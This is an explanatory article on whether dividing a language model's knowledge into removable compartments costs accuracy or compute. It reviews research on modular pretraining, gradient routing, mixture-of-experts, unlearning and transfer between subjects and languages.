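# Does dividing an AI system's knowledge into separate compartments reduce its performance?

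## What it means to compartmentalise knowledge, and how a performance cost is measured

Compartmentalising an AI system's knowledge means building the system so that different bodies of knowledge sit in different parts, and its operator can add, update, restrict or delete one of them without rebuilding the rest. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead keep everything they have learned, from French grammar to virology, in one shared set of numbers. The usual objection to compartmentalising is that it would make a system less accurate, or more expensive for the same accuracy. People who argue about this objection often have different designs and different drawbacks in mind.

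### How a language model is trained, and where its knowledge goes

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed, and works out how a small change to each weight would alter the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many thousands of steps, none of which assigns a particular fact to particular weights.

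Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers with two main components each. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position by itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that feed-forward layers make up two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and write the calculation, minus some constant terms, as

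FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying x by K compares the input with each row of K, giving one number per row. That number sets how much of the matching row of V goes into the output. Geva and colleagues treat each row of K as a key that detects a pattern, and each row of V as the memory linked to that key. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and had graduate students read the 25 passages that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the lowest layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

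In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. The prediction therefore comes from a mixture of memories, rather than from one memory that stores one fact. Single units also tend to do several jobs at once, which is why *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) treats whole neurons as probably too coarse for picking out specific knowledge. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the key-and-memory reading, in which the layer retrieves knowledge, as one interpretation of the formula.

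Knowledge ends up spread across a network because every text in the training data can change every weight. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the result as entanglement, meaning that any parameter may carry traces of many sources, and training normally destroys the record of which source contributed what. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep knowledge organised, because, as *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) observes, it works on inputs and outputs and disregards the mechanism in between. As a result, nobody has a verified record of where an ordinary model stores a fact. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such a record by training personal details into weights they had chosen beforehand.

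Two subjects can overlap to different degrees inside a model, and developers can influence how much. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text. They used a procedure that steered biology articles into a small reserved set of weights, and varied how much of the training it was applied to, from none to all. They then tried to remove biology from each model with three standard methods. For the same amount of biology forgotten, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in the least separated. With the third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have changed more than the degree of overlap, but the data and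 the removal methods were the same throughout.

### Four degrees of separation

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "modular" and offers a minimal one, under which something is modular if it breaks down into sub-units. This definition covers designs that differ greatly in whether anyone can remove a body of knowledge from them.

In the weakest form of compartmentalisation, parts of a network merely specialise, as with the key for television shows. The rest of the network can also hold the same knowledge. According to *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), specialised sub-networks may emerge on their own in ordinary networks, but they are seldom reused or recombined.

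A somewhat stronger form of separation has parts that run only on some inputs. The main case is the mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router that picks a few of them for each token. The rest don't run, which saves computation. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that experts in a standard model specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects like chemistry or history, so a text on any subject uses most of them. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions in that subject, while their own model, EMO, lost about 1. They had trained EMO so that all the tokens in a document use experts from a common pool.

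EMO is strongly modular because a user can load the mathematics experts into memory without the others, but that does not make it compartmentalised. The experiment measures whether the kept experts are good enough. A model could pass even if its attention layers, its always-active expert and half of its remaining experts all held some virology. Showing that a compartment contains a body of knowledge requires deleting the compartment and checking whether the knowledge remains in the rest of the model.

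Removable modules are designed to pass this test. Developers control which text updates which weights (gradient routing is the best-known way), so that deleting a module deletes what it learned. The natural comparison is with a model that was never trained on the text in question. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that demands the removal of one investigative article on corporate pollution. The model should lose the names of whistleblowers that appeared only in that article but keep its general knowledge of environmental law, which it learned from thousands of other texts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a harder version of the test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They delete a module and then train the model a little further on the deleted subject, using up to about half a million tokens. If performance recovers quickly, the knowledge was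 only suppressed.

Such modules normally sit beside a shared core of weights that are active on every input and hold general knowledge, so a large part of even a compartmentalised model is undivided. Designers choose how much the core may also learn from a module's training texts, and much of the argument about performance depends on that choice.

The most complete separation keeps knowledge outside the network, in documents, a database or a lookup table that the system consults while it answers. Entries there are trivial to delete. But anything the network learned about the subject during training stays in its weights, so an external store is a compartment only for knowledge that the network lacks.

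How much separation a designer needs depends on the purpose. EMO is enough for saving memory, because unused experts need not be loaded and it does no harm if they overlap with the ones in use. Updating one capability without retraining and redeploying the entire system requires parts that can change independently. Legal removal of data is more demanding, because a developer who has to remove copyrighted or personal material that was in the training text needs it to be actually gone. A developer who wants to restrict access to some knowledge also needs it to be gone for users without permission. Roland and colleagues imagine one model that offers advanced virology to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and to nobody else. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

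### Loss and the compute ratio

The standard measure of a language model's quality is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text that it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(correct token at position t, given the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens, and the unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A lower value is better. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and a token assigned 0.1 adds 2.30 nats.

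Raw loss is awkward for comparing designs, because it falls more and more slowly as training goes on. A gap of 0.01 nats is next to nothing early in a run and may be worth a good deal of computing time near the end. Roland and colleagues therefore translate losses into training compute. They take a baseline, an ordinary undivided model trained on all the data, and find the point in its training at which it was as good as the model under test. For a model M, a baseline B and a set of test texts D, the compute ratio is

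CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

where ℓ is a model's final loss on D. L is the baseline's learning curve, which gives its loss after any number of training steps, and L⁻¹ is the same curve read backwards, from a loss to a number of steps. In practice they record the baseline's loss about a hundred times during training, fit a smooth curve of the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the points, where s is the number of steps, and invert it. Steps can stand in for compute because the baseline stays the same size throughout. The fitted curve has no floor, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

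Suppose, for example, that the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes at a loss of 2.500 nats. A modular model with the same compute budget finishes at 2.508, the loss the baseline had reached after 94,000 steps. The modular model's compute ratio is 94,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.94, so dividing the model in effect wasted 6% of the training budget.

The gap of 0.008 nats means that the modular model gives the correct token a probability that is, on (geometric) average, less than 1% lower, so a ratio of 0.94 does not mean "94% as capable". These invented figures fit a curve with α = 0.05 and s₀ = 0, on which even a ratio of 0.5 is a gap of only about 0.09 nats. Because the curve is so flat, a difference of 0.01 in the ratio is roughly a thousandth of a nat, so small differences between methods deserve some suspicion. Roland and colleagues average most of their results over three training runs,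 and their error bars leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

Ratios on a deleted subject must also be interpreted differently. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues deleted the module for stories about deadlines, and the ratio on such stories dropped to 0.61. A model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65. Neither score was near zero because both models could still predict ordinary English, which makes up most of a story.

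### Three costs that are easy to confuse

One possible loss is in performance with every compartment open. It is measured by comparing the complete system with an undivided model trained with equal compute. Compute is roughly the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of weights active on each, and added modules increase the number of active weights, so Roland and colleagues train the modular model on slightly fewer tokens than the undivided one. Otherwise the modular model would use more compute and look better than it is.

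Closing a compartment can cause a separate loss of performance. The system is meant to get worse at the closed subject, so only damage to its other abilities counts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that isolating biology in a 254-million-parameter model slowed its learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers measured this after deleting the biology weights, so the figure may include damage from closing the compartment as well as from having one. The size of the loss also depends on the comparison model. Models trained without any biology articles did better on general text than the unfiltered baseline, because the same compute went into fewer subjects, so the modular model looks worse when compared with them than with the baseline.

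The open and closed costs can differ within a single model. Roland and colleagues trained a small model whose modules never took part in processing general text. Its compute ratio on general text was 0.98 with the modules deleted and 0.87 with one of them switched on, and either number could be reported as the cost of modularity.

Compartments also add storage and labelling work. In the larger experiments by Roland and colleagues, each module was a tenth the size of the main feed-forward layers, so four modules meant storing 40% more feed-forward weights, though far fewer were active at any one time. Developers also have to label text by compartment, which is hard at this scale. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.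 EMO needs no labels because it uses only document boundaries, but developers then can't choose in advance which experts will end up with virology. Whether any of this is expensive depends on the alternative. Training five versions of a model with different knowledge from scratch on filtered data would take five training runs instead of one.

### What an average can hide

Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens are easy or generic, so a small rise in the average can hide a large rise on a few specialist tokens. Suppose that dividing a model leaves 98% of tokens unaffected and adds 1 nat to the loss on the other 2%. The average rises by only 0.02 nats, but on the affected tokens the probability of the correct token falls to 37% of what it was. If those tokens are the names of proteins, a biologist would notice the difference. Roland and colleagues show something like this for sentences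 about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. When they delete the matching module, loss rises on words such as "viral", "latency" and "fission", but hardly at all on grammar and common vocabulary. They chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. Shilov and colleagues checked for the opposite distortion, in which a few very bad predictions account for a high average loss on biology, and found that the increase was spread broadly across biology text.

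Tasks with many steps can also magnify a small difference. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step calculation without error about 61% of the time, but only 36% of the time if its accuracy per step is 98%. This is arithmetic, not evidence, but the results for EMO are compatible with it. With all its experts available, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 42.4 for a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, it scored 12.0 against 13.9. GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems, so chance could move each score by about a point. EMO also scored lower on GSM8K in shorter training runs, at 4.2 against 5.2.

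Benchmarks like these would complement loss, but small models often score too low on them for the scores to be informative. Shilov and colleagues say they rely on loss because models of 64 and 254 million parameters are too small to produce meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

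## The case that compartments make a system less accurate

The argument that compartments reduce accuracy depends on transfer, in which training on one domain improves performance in another. The argument has four steps.

1. Domains share structure. A virology paper and a legal judgment follow the same grammar, and virology has chemistry in common with pharmacology and statistics in common with economics.
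2. When one set of weights learns from every domain, text from each domain can improve the model's predictions in the others.
3. A wall between two domains stops this. Each side either goes without what the other could have taught it, or learns the same thing again from its own text and stores its own copy.
4. A divided system therefore needs more data, more parameters or both to match an undivided one, and on an equal budget it is less accurate.

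A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Let S be what c domains have in common, and U₁ to U_c be what is peculiar to each. A single network has to learn S + U₁ + … + U_c. If c networks share nothing, each has to learn S separately, so together they learn (c − 1) × S more than they need to. Each network also has less data to learn from. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, point out that if a model learns a body of text making up a fraction ε of its training data with no help from the rest, it could need up to 1/ε times as much training to reach the same standard. For a subject that makes up 2% of the data, that is up to 50 times as much.

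By this argument, the loss in accuracy depends entirely on how large S is and whether an undivided network really learns S only once. Researchers have tested both.

### How much one subject teaches another

Closely related material gives the clearest gains. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 128 billion tokens of program code. Some models saw 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice, while others saw them once, mixed with 64 billion tokens of a second language. Replacing the repeat of Java with C#, which has similar syntax, lowered the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718. Models improved on six of the seven languages whichever second language was added, but did slightly worse on Python with five of its six partners. Because the comparison was with repeated text, the result applies to a developer who has run out of Java code, not to one who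 can get more.

Developers have long suspected that training on code makes models reason better about other things. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* by training models of 374 million parameters from scratch on different proportions of code, five for each proportion. In one test, the models translated English sentences with unfamiliar grammatical combinations into a logical notation. On the fitted trend, going from no code to all code would add 14.7 percentage points to accuracy on the harder sentences. Arithmetic also improved until code made up 40% to 50% of the training data. But accuracy fell on turning active sentences into passive ones, on the meanings of word parts and on general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. More code usually meant less English, which would explain some of the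 fall, but accuracy on these tasks also fell when the researchers added code without reducing the amount of English.

Studies of fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model, have found wider benefits. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on code, or on an even mix of code and prose, generally matched or beat fine-tuning on prose alone. In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 1,706 programming problems with solutions. Average scores on five question-answering tests, covering science, finance, law and medical calculations, rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points for all six models. The same training lowered one model's programming score by 6.5 points and another's mathematics score by 3.0. Yu and colleagues did no significance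 tests, and much of the gain came from two science exams. When they trained 60 models on single categories of code, all 60 improved on the five-test average, but only 45 improved when those two exams were excluded.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the opposite in a much larger study, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a 10-trillion-token corpus and trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with and without standalone program code. They kept code that appears inside explanations and replaced the missing code with more of everything else. The model with standalone code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average, and 47% lower on a set of olympiad problems. Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from texts mixing code and explanation. Their result does not show that code damages mathematical ability,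 though, because the model without standalone code was also trained on more mathematics.

I find their reverse experiment easier to interpret.

Adding mathematics text raised scores on competitive programming problems from the site Codeforces by 37%, even though it left less of the training budget for code. The same change lowered scores by 17% on a test of reasoning about what short programs do.

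The order of training also matters. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion tokens of mathematics solved 15.3% of a set of competition problems. Trained on the same data mixed together, it solved 12.1%, less than the 13.1% it solved after training on the mathematics alone.

Results are just as uneven for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains improved a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science similarly gained from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and table-reading gained little.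 The paper notes that even spurious rewards can bring out mathematical reasoning, so some of this apparent transfer may come from skills the model already had. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance, which is in tension with the Codeforces result.

Transfer between subjects is therefore real and occasionally large, but hard to predict. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) also found both gains and losses, and suggests that they depend on how similar the domains are. Similarity doesn't obviously explain the results in *The Magic Correlations* (2026), where 1-billion-parameter models trained with more code did worse on physical common sense and somewhat better on social reasoning. However, these correlations come from only three data mixtures.

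### Sutton's argument against human-designed divisions

If people can't predict which subjects help each other, they may well divide a system's knowledge in the wrong places. Critics of compartments can cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human understanding of a problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

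Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which built-in human knowledge helps at first, progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

He does not discuss compartments, but putting virology in one module and cybersecurity in another does impose a simple human scheme on the contents of a mind. Ordinary training tends to produce different divisions, such as the experts for prepositions and punctuation that Wang and colleagues found.

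The analogy is loose, however. People put knowledge into the losing methods in Sutton's essay by hand, whereas a module learns from its training text, and the designer decides only which text goes where. Sutton also doesn't object to every constraint on structure. He lists convolution, which restricts each unit in an image network to a small patch of the picture, among the few notions that modern vision systems use. The chess programs were built only to win at chess, while a developer builds a compartment so that it can be closed, and may accept some loss of accuracy in return. The essay does lead to a testable prediction. If compartments are a case of the bitter lesson, the loss of accuracy they cause should grow as models get larger.

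### Howe and Wingate's experiments

Howe and Wingate measured what happens when a model fails to share what it learns between equivalent bodies of text. They took ordinary English web text and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, and made c copies of the vocabulary. Each copy had its own token numbers, so at the start of training "apple" in one copy was as unrelated to "apple" in another as it was to "Tuesday". They then wrote each passage in one of the copies, dividing the text equally among them. This produced c languages with the same grammar, facts and statistics, but no visible sign of a connection. Unless a model discovered how the languages corresponded, it would have to learn English c times instead of once.

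The experiments used models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, trained on about 131 billion tokens. Final loss rose with the number of vocabulary copies. With eight copies, the 41.9-million-parameter model took 5.0 times as many steps as the single-vocabulary baseline to reach a loss of 4.5 nats, a compute ratio of 0.2. If the model had learned eight separate languages and still had spare capacity, the slowdown could have been up to eight times under the 1/ε rule.

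Longer training did not remove the gap, because the models levelled off at different losses. At 14.7 million parameters, the baseline's final loss was 3.932 nats. The loss was 0.154 nats higher with two copies and 0.310 higher with four. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was about 51 for the baseline, about 60 with two copies (17% higher) and about 70 with four (36% higher).

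Howe and Wingate also showed two ways to avoid this drop in performance. Each token starts training with a list of random numbers that represents it inside the network. When they gave every copy of a token, such as "apple", the same starting numbers and let training change each copy separately, the model learned as fast as the baseline and finished at the same loss. They also trained a model on a single vocabulary, duplicated its token representations, and then trained it on all the copies. The extra training needed to return to the baseline's loss was at most 2% of the original number of steps. The network therefore had room for every copy, but training from an ordinary random start did not find a way to use it.

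Howe and Wingate added passages that appeared twice, in two different vocabularies. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most settings the added passages barely changed their loss on ordinary passages, though they did lower it with eight copies. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the same passage similarly in two vocabularies closed 83% to 84% of the gap with six or eight copies, 26% with four, and none of it with two.

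Results from the largest models weakly support Sutton's prediction. At about 1 billion parameters, using eight copies raised the loss by 0.35 to 0.44 nats unless at least half of the data consisted of translations. At 14.7 million parameters, the gap was about 0.42 nats, estimated from how much of it the extra objective closed. The penalty was therefore about the same in a model nearly 70 times larger, but a gap of that size takes more compute to close at the larger model's lower loss. Howe and Wingate ran most settings only once, trained few models at the largest size, and used passages of just 64 tokens. They accept that the effect could disappear in larger models.

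In one of Howe and Wingate's experiments, separation improved accuracy. They invented 15,000 people and presented facts about each, such as birthplace and employer, in two formats: biographies, and questions with answers. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when it had to continue a biography. Recall fell to 18.8% when the model was trained on both formats in a common vocabulary, but only to 51.5% when each format had its own vocabulary. (These are averages over three runs.) The models trained on both formats answered the direct questions almost perfectly with either vocabulary arrangement, so the easier format seems to have crowded out the harder one, and separation limited the damage. Separation also meant that almost nothing learned in one format was available in the other. Howe and Wingate had chosen the number of people to strain the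 model's memory, and a model with spare capacity might show no such effect.

### Why duplicated text is a worst case

Howe and Wingate describe their construction as a worst case, and it is very different from what a designer would build. Their c languages have no content of their own, so in the accounting above every U is zero and S is the whole of English. A designer would instead give separate modules to subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, whose contents mostly differ. The shared core also already holds English, arithmetic and general science, so a module has to relearn only what its subject shares with others and the core has not learned. The 17% and 36% therefore don't indicate the usual effect of compartments.

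Howe and Wingate's models also had no separate compartments, since every vocabulary could use every attention and feed-forward weight. They use "compartmentalization" to mean that a network treats two bodies of text as unrelated when they have the same content. Much of the penalty came from competition for space in the network. The loss on English still levelled off above the baseline when they filled the second vocabulary with Russian, but it was unaffected when they used random tokens, which contain nothing to learn. A module with its own parameters would add space, but the larger model would take more storage.

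The same results suggest that an undivided network may also learn common material more than once. Howe and Wingate cite work showing that frontier models consistently fail to recall facts in one language when Wikipedia records them only in another. Their own small models learned English more slowly when trained on English and Chinese together. Dividing a model that already stores duplicate knowledge reduces its performance less.

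An earlier experiment with copied vocabularies, reported in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024), compares joint training with complete separation. The models had 85 million parameters and were trained on English books. When the text was split equally between two copies of English, the joint model reached a perplexity of 26.1 on each. A model trained on only one copy, with half as much text, reached 25.3. Two separate models would therefore have beaten the joint one for the same total training, though with twice the parameters. The two copies also had identical subject matter, which is where sharing could help most.

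The result changed with a 90/10 split. The rare copy did as well as a separate model would have done with 2.08 times as much of that copy's text. The dominant copy gained nothing measurable from the rare one, although it could have gained at most about 11%. This split is closer to the case of a small specialist module beside a large core, and it suggests that the module benefits from the core much more than the reverse. Most modular designs still let the module use the core, because the core is active whenever the module is. Schäfer and colleagues found that rarer real languages also benefit from common ones, but could not establish that imbalance was the reason.

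A core also seems able to hold what a model learns from code. When Waheed and colleagues scrambled different aspects of their code examples, disrupting the structure generally did more harm than disrupting the meaning. They also found that pseudocode could work as well as real code. If the benefit comes from practice with structured text, a developer can train the core on ordinary programs and keep only hazardous cybersecurity details in a module.

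The argument still holds where subjects overlap heavily, as Java and C# do. Virology and immunology explain many of the same mechanisms, and if each has a module that learns nothing from the other, both must learn those mechanisms from less text. Designs such as DEMix, which give each domain its own feed-forward layers, have this problem wherever they separate related material. The core can also lose accuracy if it isn't allowed to learn from virology papers, because some of them explain general biochemistry better than anything else in the training data. Letting it learn from them would recover the accuracy, but it would probably learn some virology too.

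## The case that compartments cost little or help

Defenders of compartments make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that separation barely reduces performance. That would be true if subjects had little in common (a small S, in the accounting above), or if a shared core learned the common part once for every module. The second is that separation improves performance. A small S isn't enough to show this, because it implies only that separation loses little. For separation to help, learning all the subjects in the same weights must make the system worse at some of them, or the division must itself make the problem easier to learn.

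### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic reason to expect complex systems to divide cleanly. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he observed that they usually consist of subsystems with subsystems of their own, as a body has organs, tissues and cells. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

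His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperature starts out uneven, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. So each room is almost unaffected by the others over a short period, and over a longer period it is affected only by their average temperatures.

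If knowledge is like this, a virologist needs a lot of detail about viruses but only a few summary results from statistics or chemistry. A module could hold the detail, and separating it from other modules would keep out little that the virologist needs.

Simon expected such systems to be common because they are quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts one down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only a little work. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000.)

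Simon's watchmaker example shows why stable parts help someone build a thing piece by piece, but training adjusts all of a network at once. His example of a safe is closer to learning. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. Ordinary training already provides something like these clicks, because it shows which way to adjust each weight. But a dial on the safe stays correct while the thief turns the others, whereas in a shared network an adjustment that suits one subject can spoil a setting that suited another.

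Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all possible systems, though not in nature. He also made an exception for the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries. A shared core in a modular model would similarly have strong links to most modules. His argument doesn't establish whether virology and immunology are as loosely connected as two rooms.

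### Interference between tasks

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) that when one network learns several different subtasks, the subtasks compete for the same weights, which makes learning slow and performance on new examples poor. To reduce this interference, they proposed the ancestor of today's mixture-of-experts models, in which a gating network chose one of several small expert networks for each example. A mistake would then mainly change the weights of the expert responsible, not those of experts that handle quite different examples.

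This depends on how the training program measures error. In some earlier systems, it compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' answers. Each expert then had to make up for whatever the others got wrong, so a change in one expert changed what all the others had to learn. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert's answer separately:

E = Σ pᵢ × ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Here d is the correct output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the probability that the gating network picks that expert. An expert that does better than the weighted average on some kind of example gets more of those examples in future, until one expert usually handles each kind. (For their experiments they used a related formula that trained better.)

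Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on telling apart four vowels from two acoustic measurements, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four and eight experts reached the target error after an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data, while single networks with about as many parameters needed 2,209 and 2,435. Separation roughly halved the training time but didn't improve accuracy, as all four designs classified 90% of the test examples correctly. They attributed the equal accuracy to the data, because small changes to the boundaries between vowels didn't alter which examples the system got wrong. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton reported that the modular system consistently outperformed a single network on new examples in many variations of the vowel task.

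Vowel recognition with two inputs is very different from language modelling, but interference also occurs in language models, as in Howe and Wingate's biography experiment. Interference should matter less in a network with spare capacity.

### How a division could reduce the data needed

A more ambitious argument is that a modular learner can succeed with far fewer examples. Suppose a quantity depends on six inputs, each with ten possible values. A learner that knows nothing about how the inputs combine has to fill in a table with a million entries. If the quantity is the sum of six contributions, one from each input, six tables of ten entries are enough, or 60 entries in total. A seventh input would make the large table ten times bigger but would add only ten entries to the 60.

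In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model of neural networks. In their model, the number of examples a single network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the input can vary. The number a modular network needs doesn't depend on how many ways the input can vary, provided that each module receives only a narrow summary of the input and the task has the same modular form. They also assumed that the network's output is the sum of its modules' outputs, and that the output changes linearly with the parameters, which isn't true of real networks but makes the mathematics manageable.

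A language model divided by subject meets few of these conditions. Each module normally receives the full internal representation of the text rather than a narrow summary. The saving also comes from inputs that combine several independent parts, such as a collage of unrelated photographs, whereas most documents about virology stay on that subject throughout.

Even where the conditions held, ordinary training often failed to produce the benefit. On an artificial task built from sine waves, a modular network trained in the usual way did worse than a single network. Boopathy and colleagues found that the modular network outperformed the single one when they added a preliminary step, which set each module's initial view of the input by choosing views that let small weights fit the data. On a harder version of the task with five modules, the average error was 1.30 for a single network, 0.56 for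 an ordinary modular network and 0.39 for a modular network with the extra step. The gap between the two modular networks was no larger than its standard error. In practice, the amount of data needed still rose with the complexity of the input, which they attributed to the difficulty of training modular networks.

### Whether training finds the right division

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied this difficulty by training about 20,000 small models on data whose correct division they knew. In the simplest version, each example consisted of two numbers and a label for one of several rules. Each rule multiplied the two numbers by its own pair of randomly chosen coefficients and added the results. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular system had as many modules as rules.

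Researchers compared a single network with modular systems that had to learn which module should handle which rule, and with one in which the researchers assigned a module to every rule. The assigned version performed best most often, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. With only a few rules, single networks often did about as well, and sometimes better. The systems that had to learn the division usually beat the single network, though often only slightly. Some of their modules were never used while others handled two rules, and this got worse as the number of rules increased.

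In this study the imposed division beat the learned one, a better result for human-designed divisions than Sutton's essay would suggest. But the researchers had written the rules, so their division was guaranteed to be correct, which is not true of a boundary between virology and the rest of biology. The data also suited separation, because one rule's coefficients could not be inferred from another's. S was therefore close to zero and nearly everything was U, the reverse of Howe and Wingate's copied vocabularies. Mittal and colleagues also gave their models an endless supply of new examples, so the study did not test whether modules help when data is scarce.

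### Measured transfer between languages

Human languages lie between these two extremes. French and Swahili have different words and grammar, but people use them to describe the same world. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with more than 400 languages and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers defined a transfer score for pairs of languages. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language, then counted how many tokens a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss when half of its training text was in a second language. If the second language neither helps nor harms, the model needs 84 billion tokens in total, and the score is zero. Needing 63 billion gives a score of +0.5, and needing 105 billion gives −0.5. At a score of zero, two separate models together take as much training compute as one joint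 model.

Longpre and colleagues found that related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and that English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language in the comparison. On the study's normalised scale, pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that didn't averaged −0.39, so interference was more typical than help. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Help was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11), although the effects were more even between related languages that shared a script.

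These scores come from models of a fixed size, which have to fit two languages into the space of one. To find out what happens when the model can grow, Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on each language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fit gave φ = 0.11, which means that additional languages use up capacity, and ψ = −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text when the model learns others as well. According to the formula, a model can take on four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language.

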